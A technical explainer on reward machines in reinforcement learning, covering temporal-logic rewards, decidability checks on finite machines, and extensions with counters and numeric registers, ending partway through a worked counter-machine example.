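# Reward machines and temporal-logic rewards with counters, stacks and numeric registers

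## Reward machines, temporal logic and the checks that finite memory allows

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act by trial and error. After each action, its environment changes and it receives a number, the reward, whose total over time it tries to maximize. A reward machine (RM) expresses the rule that produces this number, which someone has to write, as a finite automaton, a device with a fixed list of states that moves from one state to another as events happen and outputs a reward at each move. The idea dates from 2018, and *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gave the definition on which later work builds.

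Because an RM has a finite number of states, a designer can compute before training whether the reward is attainable, whether two versions of a task agree, and whether two tasks are compatible. But a finite number of states is not enough for some tasks, such as "Deliver as many coffees as you collected letters", which requires a tally with no upper limit. Since 2019, researchers have proposed machines with counters, stacks and registers to keep such a tally. These additions may make some of the checks impossible, so the finite case comes first.

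### A task whose reward depends on the past

A robot moves one cell at a time north, south, east or west on a five-by-five grid. The middle row holds, from west to east, an empty cell, the mail room, the centre of the grid, the office, and the cell where the robot starts. Its task is to collect the mail and then deliver it to the office, for a reward of 1.

The usual model for this setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set S of states (here the 25 cells), a finite set A of actions, a probability p(s′|s,a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r(s,a,s′), and a discount factor γ with 0 < γ ≤ 1. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, so a γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The agent looks for the policy with the largest expected return. The shortest solution of the mail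 task takes five steps, west through the office and the centre to the mail room, then back east to the office. With γ = 0.9, its return is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

The mail task does not fit this model as it stands. A step from the centre into the office gives a reward of 1 if the robot has the mail and 0 if it does not, although s, a and s′ are the same in both cases. A reward that depends on the history in this way is non-Markovian. The shortest route crosses the centre twice, first westward and then eastward. A deterministic policy that sees only the current cell cannot follow this route, because it has to choose the same direction both times. Its best option is to walk around the centre on the way back, which takes two more steps and lowers the return to 0.9⁶, about 0.53.

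### The labelling function, the machine and the product

An RM reads labels rather than cells. A labelling function L maps each environment step (s, a, s′) to the set of events that happen in that step. The mail task needs two events, m for reaching the mail room and o for reaching the office. L gives {m} for a step that ends in the mail room, {o} for one that ends in the office, and the empty set { } for all others. The designer has to choose the events and, where necessary, build L by hand, as Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019) point out in *LTL and Beyond*. The checks below all assume that L is correct, but real sensors make mistakes. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) handle these mistakes in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* by tracking a probability distribution over machine states instead of a single state.

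The machine itself consists of a finite set U of states, an initial state u0, a set F of terminal states, a transition function δᵤ that takes a state and a label to the next state, and a reward function δᵣ. In what Toro Icarte and colleagues call a simple reward machine, δᵣ takes a state and a label to a number. In their general version each state outputs a whole reward function over environment steps. The simple form is enough for the mail task, which needs three states:

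- In u0 the robot has no mail. A label containing m moves the machine to u1; any other label leaves it in u0. Both pay 0.
- In u1 the robot carries the mail. A label containing o moves the machine to u2 and pays 1; any other label leaves it in u1 and pays 0.
- u2 is terminal, and the episode ends there.

The labels along the five-step route are {o}, { }, {m}, { }, {o}. The machine passes through states u0, u0, u0, u1, u1, u2 and outputs rewards of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. The first visit to the office gives no reward because the machine is in u0 at that point.

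If the agent sees the machine state along with the cell, the missing history is back. The product is the MDP whose states are pairs ⟨s,u⟩ of an environment state and a machine state, with the transition probabilities

p′(⟨s′,u′⟩ | ⟨s,u⟩, a) = p(s′|s,a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s,a,s′)), and 0 otherwise,

except that a terminal machine state never changes. With 25 cells and 3 machine states the product has 75 states. Its reward is Markovian, so any reinforcement learning algorithm applies, and Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that a policy earns the same expected return in the product as in the original task. The robot can now go west in ⟨centre, u0⟩ and east in ⟨centre, u1⟩.

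If the episode stops at delivery, only 49 of the 75 pairs can occur. The robot cannot be in the mail room in u0, since arriving there moves the machine to u1, and it cannot be in the office in u1. The state u2 occurs only in the office, so the total is 24 + 24 + 1 = 49.

### Writing the task as a formula

Designers often find a logical formula easier to write than an automaton. Linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf) describes finite sequences of labels. Its formulas combine events with "not", "and" and two temporal operators. X φ ("next") is true at a position if a next position exists and φ is true there. φ U ψ ("until") is true at a position if ψ is true there or at some later position, and φ is true at every position from the current one until just before then. In practice, formulas often use two abbreviations, F φ ("eventually φ") for true U φ and G φ ("always φ") for ¬F¬φ.

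The mail task becomes

F(m ∧ X F o),

The condition is that the robot reaches the mail room (m) at some point and the office (o) at some later point. The sequence {o}, { }, {m}, { }, {o} satisfies it because m holds at the third position and o at the fifth, but the first four labels alone do not, because o does not hold after m.

For every LTLf formula there is a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) that accepts exactly the sequences satisfying it. Like an RM, a DFA has states, an initial state and a transition function, but it has a set of accepting states instead of rewards. It accepts a sequence if it is in an accepting state when the sequence ends. The DFA for F(m ∧ X F o) has the same three states as the mail machine, and u2 is its accepting state. In the teaching slides *Lecture 2*, Alechina and Logan turn a DFA into an RM that rewards completing a task. They give a reward of 0 to transitions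 to non-terminal states, a positive reward such as 1 to transitions to an accepting terminal state, and a negative reward to transitions to a terminal state that signals failure.

In *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)*, Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017) attach a reward to a formula and give it after every step at which the history so far satisfies the formula. Once F(m ∧ X F o) is true it stays true, so under this rule a robot that kept acting after the delivery would receive a reward of 1 at every further step. The mail machine avoids this by stopping in u2. Brafman and colleagues also show how the formula itself can prevent repeated rewards. The formula ¬g U (g ∧ last), where "last" marks the end of the sequence, is true only the first time the goal g holds.

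LTLf can express only some of the tasks that finite automata can recognise. For example, a two-state machine can reward every second visit to the office, but no LTLf formula expresses "an even number of visits". *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) presents LDLf, which adds regular expressions and can express every regular task, meaning every task that a finite automaton can recognise. Testing whether a formula is satisfiable is in the same complexity class for both logics.

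The translation into a DFA first produces a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states for the same label and can be exponentially larger than the formula. Making it deterministic can cause a second exponential increase in size. *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (2025) gives the upper bound as 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is roughly the number of distinct subformulas. F(m ∧ X F o) has about six, so the bound is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ states, although the automaton needs only three. According to *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026), translating ordinary LTL, which describes infinite sequences, into deterministic automata is also doubly exponential.

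Measured sizes are far below the bound, but they grow. In *LTLf Synthesis on Probabilistic Systems*, Wells, Kavraki and colleagues (2020) translated formulas that require a robot to reach n goals in any order while avoiding certain cells, and built the products with a 10 × 10 grid.

| Goals | DFA states | Product states |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 881 |
| 8 | 258 | 24,421 |
| 9 | 514 | 48,485 |
| 10 | 1,026 | 96,357 |

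The automaton sizes follow 2ⁿ + 2, as expected for a machine that must distinguish every subset of goals already visited. The translator handled 17 goals, producing an output file of more than 10 gigabytes, but ran out of memory at 18.

The translation always finishes and yields a finite machine, though that machine can be large. Any check that an algorithm can perform on finite machines can therefore be performed on formulas too, by translating them first.

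### Four checks on a finite machine

The first check is to build the product, which shows how large the learning problem is. The search starts from the initial pair of environment state and machine state, tries every action, reads the label of each possible step, and adds the resulting pairs until no new ones appear. The product has at most |S| × |U| states and usually somewhat fewer. Three goals on the 10 × 10 grid give 100 × 10 = 1,000 possible pairs, of which Wells and colleagues found 881 reachable. On a 100 × 100 grid with eight goals, their product had 2,568,721 states. Most of that size came from the environment, which had 10,000 cells, while the machine had 258 states.

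Reachability of reward, the second check, comes in a weak and a strong form. The weak form looks at the machine alone and asks whether any sequence of labels leads it to pay. A graph search from u0 answers this in time proportional to the number of states and transitions. It catches contradictions in the specification. Suppose a designer adds "never enter the office" to the mail task:

F(m ∧ X F o) ∧ G ¬o.

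If a formula is unsatisfiable, no path in its automaton reaches an accepting state, so no amount of training will earn the reward. De Giacomo and Vardi showed that checking satisfiability is PSPACE-complete, so an algorithm can do it with memory polynomial in the length of the formula. The algorithm doesn't need to hold the full automaton, which can be doubly exponential in that length, in memory at once.

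A machine that can pay in principle may still never pay in a given building. If a wall surrounds the office, the weak check finds nothing wrong. The strong form therefore asks for the maximum probability, over all policies, of reaching a pair in the product where the reward has been paid. Let x(s,u) stand for that probability from the pair ⟨s,u⟩. Set x = 1 at every rewarded pair. Everywhere else require x ≥ 0 and, for each action a,

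x(s,u) ≥ Σ p′(⟨s′,u′⟩ | ⟨s,u⟩, a) · x(s′,u′).

The maximum probabilities are the smallest numbers that satisfy all these inequalities, and a linear program finds them in time polynomial in the size of the product. The mail task has 75 unknowns, with four inequalities for each pair that is not already a target. If the office is walled off, the maximum probability from the start is 0. If the robot can only enter the office by a step that sends it down a stairwell one time in ten, that probability is at most 0.9.

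Bao, Sakaue and Watanabe (2026) note in *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* that a deterministic policy that looks only at the current state attains the maximum, so further memory doesn't help on the product. They also note that value iteration, which starts from a rough estimate and improves it by repeated sweeps over the states, often beats general linear-programming software on common benchmarks, even though it needs exponentially many sweeps in the worst case. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) gives the total complexity, starting from a formula, as doubly exponential in the size of the formula and polynomial in the size of the MDP.

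Unlike the weak check, the strong check needs the transition probabilities, which the agent in reinforcement learning normally does not know. A designer with an explicit model of the environment can run it, but one with only a physical robot can run only the weak check, which searches the reward machine. The strong check is worth running where possible because it is easy to write a degenerate specification. Wells and colleagues paired more than 70 randomly generated formulas with grid environments and found only one case where the maximum probability of satisfying the formula was strictly between 0 and 1. A careful engineer would not write formulas at random, but the experiment shows how many syntactically valid formulas are trivial or impossible to satisfy in a particular environment.

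The third check finds states that behave alike, and can be used to compare two machines (equivalence) or to shrink one (minimisation). Two machines are equivalent if they give the same rewards on every sequence of labels. The equivalence check runs both in lockstep from their initial states and records the pairs of states they reach. The machines are equivalent if, in every recorded pair, they give the same reward for each label. Otherwise, the label sequence that leads to different rewards is a counterexample the designer can read. Machines with k and l states have at most k × l pairs to examine.

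A single step labelled {m, o} satisfies F(m ∧ F o) but not F(m ∧ X F o), so the lockstep run finds a difference between the two formulas at once. No step on the mail grid has both labels, so the two formulas reward exactly the same behaviour there. The designer can confirm this by running the comparison inside the environment, over triples of a cell and two machine states. There are at most 25 × 3 × 3 = 225 such triples.

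Within a single machine, the third check becomes minimisation. It groups states that give the same reward on every label, splits any group whose members move to different groups on the same label, and repeats until nothing splits. The remaining groups are the states of the smallest equivalent machine. This takes polynomial time, and for a DFA the minimal form is unique. If a designer had written one state for "carrying the mail, has passed the office before" and another for "carrying the mail, has not passed the office before", the procedure would merge them, because they give the same rewards whatever happens next. Brafman and colleagues proved that a product built from separately minimised automata, one for each reward formula, contains no redundant states. Their proof relies on keeping track of which formula each reward comes from. If only the total reward matters, more states may merge.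 For example, if one formula gives a reward of 1 when the latest step has the label m and another gives 1 when it lacks that label, the total is always 1 and the machine needs only one state.

The fourth check, conjunction, combines the automata for two tasks into one that requires both. Each of its states is a pair with one state from each automaton. Both automata read the same label at each step, and a pair is accepting when both of its states are. If the robot must also fetch coffee and bring it to the office, a second task with three states, the combined automaton has at most nine states and its product with the grid has at most 225. The designer can search the combined automaton for a reachable accepting state to check whether the two tasks contradict each other. Each added task can multiply the number of states, so ten three-state tasks can produce up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states.

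Conjunction gives a reward only when both tasks are complete. Brafman and colleagues instead use the same pairs of states to add up a separate reward for each formula that holds. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2019), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, apply this sum to an agent that already has its own reward. In their example, an outside authority requires a robot serving at a party to give everyone exactly one drink and one snack, and no alcohol to minors. The agent doesn't need access to the ages and identities on which the rule depends, but it does need the automaton states as additional inputs. Like the mail robot, it could not otherwise act differently at different stages of the task.

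### Decidable, semi-decidable, undecidable

All four procedures work through a finite set of states or pairs, so they always halt. A yes-or-no question is decidable if a single algorithm halts with the right answer on every input. For finite RMs, it is decidable whether an RM can ever give its reward and whether two RMs are equivalent. A decidable question can still take a lot of computation to answer, as the doubly exponential translation shows.

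A question is semi-decidable if some algorithm halts and answers yes whenever the answer is yes, but may run forever when the answer is no. For example, a program can check whether any sequence of events earns the reward from a machine with unlimited memory by trying all sequences in order of length. The program finds such a sequence if one exists, but otherwise it never stops, and running it longer never shows that the answer is no. For a finite RM, the search can stop once it has seen every reachable state.

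A question is undecidable if no algorithm halts with the right answer on every input. The standard example is whether an arbitrary program eventually halts. That question is also semi-decidable, because one can run the program and wait for it to halt. Undecidability concerns the whole class of inputs, so a designer may still be able to settle the question for a particular machine, by a proof or by a method that works on a narrower class.

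### Training every machine state from one step

Finite memory also speeds up learning. The designer's software has the RM even when it has no model of the environment, so after each step it can compute what would have happened if the machine had been in another state. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM).

Suppose the robot takes action a in cell s and arrives in s′. Plain learning on the product would use one experience, the one for the actual machine state. CRM goes through every non-terminal machine state ū, computes the next state ū′ = δᵤ(ū, L(s,a,s′)) and the reward r̄ that the machine would have paid, and hands all of these experiences to the learner. In Q-learning, which keeps an estimate q(s,u,a) of the return from taking action a in ⟨s,u⟩, each of them triggers the update

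q(s,ū,a) ← q(s,ū,a) + α · [r̄ + γ · max q(s′,ū′,a′) − q(s,ū,a)],

where the maximum runs over the next actions a′ and α is the learning rate. If the episode ends, the term with the maximum drops out.

The robot's first move takes it into the office without the mail. From this move, it learns that the step earns nothing in state u0 but would earn 1 in state u1, where it counts as a delivery. The robot has thus learned something about delivering mail before it has ever found the mail room.

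The invented experiences do not distort the result, because the environment moves from s to s′ with the same probability whatever state the machine is in. Toro Icarte and colleagues used this to prove that tabular Q-learning with CRM still converges to an optimal policy, provided the agent tries every state–action pair infinitely often. CRM requires an off-policy learner, which can use experience that its current policy did not generate. At every step it makes one update for each machine state, which means two updates for the mail machine and around a thousand for the ten-goal automaton. A machine with infinitely many configurations would need infinitely many updates per step, so CRM cannot work unchanged on machines with unbounded memory.

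### Where the finite machine stops

Toro Icarte and colleagues wrote that a reward machine can express any Markovian reward with one state. It can also express a non-Markovian reward if that reward depends on the history only through a finite set of regular expressions. It cannot express rewards that need other distinctions, and their example is counting how many times the agent has reached a state. They mean a count without an upper limit, since a machine with four states can count to three. They wrote that such rewards require an external memory, which they left to future work.

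As of November 2026, the standard reward machine (RM) is still a finite-state machine. In *RM-VLM* (2026), Parac, Ardon and colleagues have a language model write the RM from a plain description of the task and a vision-language model supply the labels from images, but they still define the RM with "a finite set of states". Parac, Nodari and colleagues likewise describe RMs as finite-state machines. Work on adding external memory has developed separately. In their slides, under the heading "Beyond regular specifications", Alechina and Logan cover pushdown reward machines, which add a stack, and counting reward automata, which add counters. They note that a counting reward automaton with two counters can encode any problem that a Turing machine can represent.

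## Deciding whether a task needs more than finite memory

A reward machine only has to remember what can affect later rewards. A designer can therefore decide whether a task needs a counter or a stack by asking how many histories the machine has to tell apart. If that number is finite, a finite machine is enough. The wording of the task is a poor guide. "Deliver at least three parcels" involves counting but needs only four states, while no finite number of states is enough for "see the letter A some number of times, then B, then C as many times as A".

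### Histories that have to stay apart

A history is the sequence of labels so far, and a continuation is any sequence that could follow it. Two histories are distinguishable if some continuation completes the task after one but not the other. In the mail task, a robot that has crossed the office without the mail and a robot that has not moved have indistinguishable histories, because the same continuations complete the task for both. A robot that has the mail has a history distinguishable from both of these, because a single step into the office completes the task only for that robot.

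Two distinguishable histories must lead to different machine states. If they led to the same state, the machine would pass through the same states on any continuation and give the same rewards. *Notes on State Minimization* (Trevisan and Williams, 2017) calls a set of histories a distinguishing set if every pair in it is distinguishable. If a task has a distinguishing set of k histories, any machine for it has at least k states, and if the set is infinite, no finite machine exists.

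The Myhill–Nerode theorem adds the converse, and Malkin (2024) sketches a short proof in *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem and Implications*. Indistinguishable histories form a class. If there are finitely many classes, a machine with one state per class recognises the task, and no smaller machine does. When the label a follows the history x, the machine moves from the class of x to the class of xa. This move is the same for every history in the class. If x and y are in the same class, no continuation z can separate xa from ya, because a followed by z would then separate x from y.

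The theorem concerns tasks that a history either completes or does not. The same argument works for machines that give several different rewards, if two histories count as "distinguishable" when some continuation earns different rewards after each. A reward of n for the nth visit to a room needs more than finite memory, because any two histories with different numbers of visits earn different rewards on the next visit.

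As a procedure, the test runs as follows:

1. Start a list with the empty history.
2. Extend each history on the list by each possible label.
3. Compare every new history with those already on the list. Drop it if it is indistinguishable from one of them, and keep it otherwise.
4. If a whole round adds nothing, stop. The length of the list is the number of states the task needs.
5. If the list keeps growing, look for a rule that gives a separating continuation for every pair in an infinite family of histories. Such a rule proves that no finite machine is enough.

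This procedure is meant to be done by hand, since steps 3 and 5 require proofs. A long list does not by itself prove that a task needs more than finite memory. Malkin considers the strings of 0s and 1s whose nth-to-last symbol is 1. For a robot, the task might be to stop when the tenth-to-last step was a visit to the charging station. The machine has to remember which of the last ten steps were such visits, because each of them will in turn become the tenth-to-last. The list therefore grows to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 classes and then stops, so the task is regular.

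### Two tasks with opposite answers

For "at least three parcels", only the number of deliveries matters, because steps without a delivery change nothing. The procedure keeps the histories with zero, one, two and three deliveries. If two of these have i and j deliveries, with i < j, then adding 3 − j deliveries to both completes the task in the second but not in the first, so they belong to different classes. A fourth delivery creates no new class, because the task is already complete after three and stays complete. There are therefore four classes, and four states are enough.

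The A-B-C task comes from *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023). An agent moves on a grid where some positions carry letters, and it has to observe A N times, then B, then C N times. N varies randomly between episodes. One position shows A until the agent has observed it N times, and then shows B. The agent sees only its own position and the letter there.

In the A-B-C task, a B followed by k Cs completes the task after k As but not after any other number of As. For example, B, C, C, C completes it after three As but not after five. Any two of the histories A, AA, AAA and so on are therefore distinguishable, and since there are infinitely many of them, no finite reward machine can express the task. Malkin uses the same continuation, with a second run of the first letter in place of the Cs, to show that no finite automaton recognises palindromes. Malkin's proof for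 strings with equally many 0s and 1s also covers the task "deliver as many coffees as you collected letters", because k deliveries complete it only after k letters. Bester and colleagues handle the A-B-C task with a machine that has two working states and one counter.

Whether a task needs more than finite memory depends on the labels. Suppose the mail room has a display that shows whether any letters still await a coffee, and the labelling function reports an event when the display shows that none do. The reward machine then needs only two states, because it just waits for this event. The environment or the labelling function's code now keeps the tally, so checks on the reward machine will not find mistakes in it.

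### What a bound changes

If N is at most 10, the A-B-C task becomes regular. The machine needs 11 states to count up, one for each number of As from zero to ten, and 10 states to count down, one for each number of Cs remaining from ten to one. These 21 working states lead to two terminal states, one for success and one for failure. A maximum count of M requires 2M + 1 working states, so a limit of 100 requires 201.

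A fixed horizon H imposes such a bound even if the task description has none. The set of labels is finite, so only finitely many label sequences have length at most H. Any set of these sequences is a finite language, and every finite language is regular. Under the test, all histories longer than H fall into one class because none can be extended to a sequence in the set, and only finitely many shorter histories remain. The bound this proof gives on the number of classes can be very loose. Three events give eight possible labels and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ sequences of 100 labels. But in an episode of 100 steps, the agent can complete the A-B-C task only for N up to 49, because the task takes 2N + 1 observations. A machine with 99 working states gives exactly the same rewards in such an episode as the unbounded specification.

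Bester and colleagues themselves rely on a fixed horizon. They limit every counter to the horizon multiplied by the largest amount that one transition can add to a counter. With a horizon of 100 and increments of 1, a counter has 101 possible values. Their two-state machine then has at most 202 configurations, and an ordinary reward machine with one state for each would give the same rewards. Any program that runs the task also has to use a largest N, because they describe N as uniformly distributed over all natural numbers and no such distribution exists.

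In fixed-horizon experiments, a counter helps the person writing the machine but does not enlarge the class of tasks an agent can learn. The description is shorter and stays the same when N or the horizon grows. In an office task, Bester and colleagues ask the agent to collect a random number of letters, make one coffee for each, and deliver everything. Their machine has three working states and two counters, however many letters there are. The equivalent reward machine needs a state for every combination of stage and counter values. They had to generate these machines with a program, and report that such machines are hard to specify and verify.

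Their evidence on training speed is weaker. On the related task of N As, then B, then C, then N Ds, they compared one counter machine with separate reward machines for each N over 40 trials. The counter machine needed fewer environment steps because the agent trained once for all values of N, while the reward machines each required a new policy. But a single reward machine can cover many values of N. For N from 1 to 10, it needs 31 working states, while ten separate machines need 130 in total. If this single machine has one state for each counter configuration, counterfactual training (CRM) on it makes the same updates as their algorithm makes on the counter machine. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of training on all values of N together, which the single reward machine would also provide.

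### Writing with numbers and training without them

Unfolding replaces bounded memory by one machine state for each value it can take. A designer can write the task compactly with numbers and leave the large machine to a program. Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks*, do this with what they call numeric reward machines. (An earlier paper, *Numeric Reward Machines* by Levina, Pappas and colleagues, proposed numeric features such as the distance to a piece of gold.)

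The running example is a delivery task on a walled grid. The agent picks up a box by entering its cell, can carry only one at a time, and must bring all the boxes to a station. The numeric machine has two working states, one for fetching a box and one for delivering it. A variable w counts the boxes not yet collected. The machine reads a three-valued feature instead of w itself. The feature shows whether w has just decreased and is still above its lower bound, is at its lower bound, or neither.

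The feature has the same value whether w increases or stays the same. It suits a list of jobs that only gets shorter, but it cannot by itself track a count that goes up and down, such as letters collected minus coffees delivered.

An agent cannot usefully train on the numeric machine directly. With eight boxes the fetching state covers eight stages of the task, each with different boxes left, and what the agent learns at one stage overwrites what it learned at another. Levina and colleagues therefore translate the machine into an ordinary one, under five assumptions:

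- Every numeric variable is discrete and has a lower and an upper bound. A continuous variable would lead to infinitely many states.
- The agent can tell whether each Boolean event has happened. It can also tell whether a variable has decreased or reached its goal.
- The values of a variable correspond to a finite collection of subtasks.
- The agent may complete the subtasks of one collection in any order.
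- Each environment step completes at most one subtask per variable, and completing one moves the machine to its next state.

The translation follows the numeric machine's transitions and creates new states for the subtasks that remain. For two boxes, the ordinary machine has seven working states: one for the start, two for carrying the first box (either box 1 or box 2), two for fetching the other box, and two for carrying it to the station. The last two states differ only in the order the agent collected the boxes, which no longer matters.

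### One state for each set of remaining subtasks

The Myhill–Nerode test gives the smallest possible size for such machines. Take ten subtasks that an agent can complete in any order, such as touching ten coloured balls. Two histories with the same completed subtasks are indistinguishable. If one history includes a subtask that the other lacks, performing the nine other subtasks next completes the task only after the first history. Each subset of subtasks therefore has its own class, giving 2¹⁰ = 1,024 classes. Levina and colleagues describe the difficulty as having to track N! orders, which is 3,628,800 for ten subtasks, but a machine only needs to track which subtasks are complete.

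In the delivery task, the machine must also store whether the agent is carrying a box. The numbers of working states below follow from the structure of the task.

| Boxes | Every order kept apart | Only the remaining set kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | 531 | 62 |
| 8 | 178,881 | 510 |
| 10 | 16,099,401 | 2,046 |

Standard minimisation reduces the machines in the middle column to those in the right-hand column. The basic algorithm that Trevisan and Williams describe takes time proportional to the square of the number of states, and they mention a faster one, but both require a program to build the large machine first. Levina and colleagues avoid this with an agenda reward machine, which labels every state with its distance from the start, the set of subtasks still to do (the agenda), and the current objective. The translation treats states with the same label as one state, so it can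 merge the two states for the last delivery while building the machine.

The agenda also helps with a flaw in counterfactual training. CRM assumes that a step would have had the same label in every machine state. This is false in the delivery task if the agent observes only its position. After the agent has taken box 1, entering that box's cell produces no event, but CRM still uses the step to update the states in which box 1 has not been taken. This would teach the agent that going there achieves nothing. Levina and colleagues restrict the counterfactual experiences to machine states that the agent can still reach from its current one, and the agenda labels make more of these states identifiable.

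### Learning one policy for each subtask

Even the smallest machine doubles in size with every added subtask, and ordinary Q-learning must estimate separate values for each state. Levina and colleagues reduce this work with a coupled reward machine. The agenda machine has one state for "fetch any of boxes 1, 2 and 3". The coupled machine replaces it with three states, one per box, and the agent is in all three at once.

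Their algorithm, Q-learning with coupled reward machines (CoRM, also written QCoRM), learns on two levels. On the lower level, it learns one policy for each subtask, such as "reach box 2" or "reach the station", and uses it wherever the subtask occurs in the machine. Every environment step updates the policies for all the boxes on the agenda. On the upper level, it records the fewest steps any episode so far has taken from each machine state to the end of the task. The agent normally chooses the subtask with the lowest number. In the two-box example, it starts with box 2 because finishing then takes 10 steps, compared with 12 if it starts with box 1. With a small probability (0.1 in the experiments), it tries another order, favouring orders it has not used.

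A policy that completes its own subtask as fast as possible may be bad for the whole task. An agent that has to touch several moving balls may do better to slow down before one ball so that it can turn towards the next. CoRM therefore rewards completed subtasks only after the episode ends. The reward for each subtask is 1 if the episode was as short as the best one so far. If it was ΔK steps longer, and all the immediate rewards are equal, the reward is γ^(ΔK + 1), down to a minimum that the designer sets. With γ = 0.9, an episode five steps longer than the best gives 0.9⁶, or about 0.53.

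For eight boxes on a 10 × 10 grid with four actions, CoRM needs nine policies with 3,600 action values in total, while Q-learning on the agenda machine needs 510 × 100 × 4 = 204,000 action values. CoRM's storage still grows exponentially with the number of boxes, because its upper level stores a number for every state of the coupled machine. It stores only 1,279 numbers for eight boxes but about 11.5 million for twenty.

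Levina and colleagues compared CoRM with plain Q-learning and with CRM, running the two older methods on both ordinary and agenda machines. They limited each run to one million steps and 40 hours, and reported medians over ten random seeds.

- **Delivery**, with two to eight boxes on 10 × 10 grids. CoRM converged fastest, followed by CRM with agenda machines and then CRM with ordinary machines. With more than five boxes, the ordinary machines exhausted the 16 GiB of memory.
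- **Office**, with coffee for two to six offices. CoRM was again fastest. Agenda machines gave CRM no advantage over ordinary ones here, because offices and coffee machines do not disappear after use.
- **Water**, a continuous area in which the agent has to touch two to five moving balls in any order. With neural networks in place of tables, CoRM still converged fastest. When the researchers replaced the reward based on episode length by a constant 1 for each subtask, the agent settled on worse policies.

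CRM's running time grew exponentially with the number of subtasks, while CoRM's grew linearly. Some of CoRM's lead in learning speed may come from more frequent feedback, because it gave a reward for every completed subtask, while the other methods gave a single reward of 1 at the end of the whole task. CoRM is guaranteed to be optimal only in deterministic environments. Its upper level relies on the shortest run so far, so when outcomes are random, one lucky run can make a poor order of subtasks look best. Levina and colleagues plan to use the expected number of steps instead.

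### When unfolding is the right choice

Unfolding is a good choice when the task really has a bound and the unfolded machine fits in memory. The unfolded machine is an ordinary reward machine, so the product, reachability, equivalence and conjunction checks still work. For the A-B-C task with N up to 10 on a grid of 25 cells, the product has at most 23 × 25 = 575 states. If another version of the task has a limit of 12, the equivalence check examines at most 23 × 27 = 621 pairs of machine states and returns a sequence with 11 As as a counterexample. The designer can review a short description with a counter and a general program that unfolds it, instead of writing the 23 states by hand.

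The more visible problem with unfolding is that the resulting machine can be too large. With one counter, the number of states grows in proportion to the counter's limit, but with several, the numbers of possible values multiply. Two counters that each go up to 100 have 101² = 10,201 combinations of values, so the three-state office machine of Bester and colleagues would unfold into as many as 30,603 states. Each additional unordered subtask also doubles the number of states, as the delivery task shows.

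A wrong bound is harder to notice, because the checks examine the task with the limit built in. Suppose the designer sets the limit at 10 and an episode contains 11 As. If the machine moves to its failure state, an agent that then observes B and 11 Cs has done the task correctly but receives no reward. If the count stays at 10, the machine rewards 10 Cs instead of 11, and the agent learns to stop one short.

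A designer who has a model of the environment can check whether the limit is high enough. The designer adds a separate overflow state, which the machine enters whenever a count would exceed the limit, and then searches the product of the model and the machine for any agent behaviour that reaches that state. If there is none, the unfolded machine gives exactly the same rewards as the unbounded specification in that environment. Otherwise, the search returns a sequence of steps that exceeds the limit, and the designer can raise the limit or use a machine with a real counter.

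## Counting events with counters

A counting reward automaton (CRA) is a reward machine with a fixed number of counters, each holding a whole number with no upper limit. Bester and colleagues introduced it in December 2023 by adding rewards to the counter machine, which computer scientists have studied since the 1960s. In theory, a CRA can express far more tasks than a finite reward machine, but it loses this advantage if its counters have an upper limit, as they do in the published training method.

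### States, counters and zero tests

A CRA with k counters has a finite set U of working states, a finite set F of terminal states and an initial state u0. Its counters start at zero. Its configuration is a pair ⟨u,c⟩, where u is the current state and c lists the k counter values. Transitions can depend on whether a counter is zero, but not on its exact nonzero value. The zero test Z(c) replaces each nonzero value with 1, so the values (0, 7) become (0, 1).

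The transition function has the form

δ: U × (Σ ∪ {ε}) × {0,1}ᵏ → (U ∪ F) × ℤᵏ,

where Σ is the set of labels. It takes the current state, the label and the result of the zero test, and returns the next state and a whole number to add to each counter. The designer writes these numbers into the machine as constants, such as +1, −1 or +49. A second function, λ, takes the same three inputs and returns the reward. The symbol ε stands for the absence of a label. A transition on ε is a silent transition, which the machine can make without waiting for the environment. An ordinary reward machine is a CRA that never changes its counters.

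In the 2023 definition, a counter cannot fall below zero. A designer can ensure this by subtracting 1 only on transitions that require a non-zero counter. If the machine tracks a difference that can be negative, its state has to store the sign. Take the task "deliver as many coffees as you collected letters", with a finish event at which the robot claims its reward. The robot may deliver coffees before it collects letters. The state records whether letters or coffees are ahead, and the counter records by how many. While letters are ahead, a letter adds 1 and a coffee subtracts 1. While coffees are ahead, a coffee adds 1 and a letter subtracts 1. When the counter is zero, the next letter or coffee adds 1 and sets the state to match. At the finish event, the machine gives a reward of 1 if the counter is zero and 0 otherwise. Two working states and one counter are enough for any number of letters.

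### The A-B-C machine on three As

The machine that Bester and colleagues drew for the A-B-C task (N As, then B, then N Cs) has one counter and two working states, u0 and u1. It relies on four rules:

- In u0, an A adds 1 to the counter.
- In u0, a B moves the machine to u1 if the counter is not zero.
- In u1, a C subtracts 1 if the counter is not zero.
- In u1, if the counter is zero, the machine moves to the terminal state and pays 1, whatever the label.

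For N = 3, leaving out the steps on which the agent sees no letter, the machine runs as follows.

| Label | Zero test | Change | Configuration afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | ⟨u0, 0⟩ | |
| A | 0 | +1 | ⟨u0, 1⟩ | 0 |
| A | 1 | +1 | ⟨u0, 2⟩ | 0 |
| A | 1 | +1 | ⟨u0, 3⟩ | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | ⟨u1, 3⟩ | 0 |
| C | 1 | −1 | ⟨u1, 2⟩ | 0 |
| C | 1 | −1 | ⟨u1, 1⟩ | 0 |
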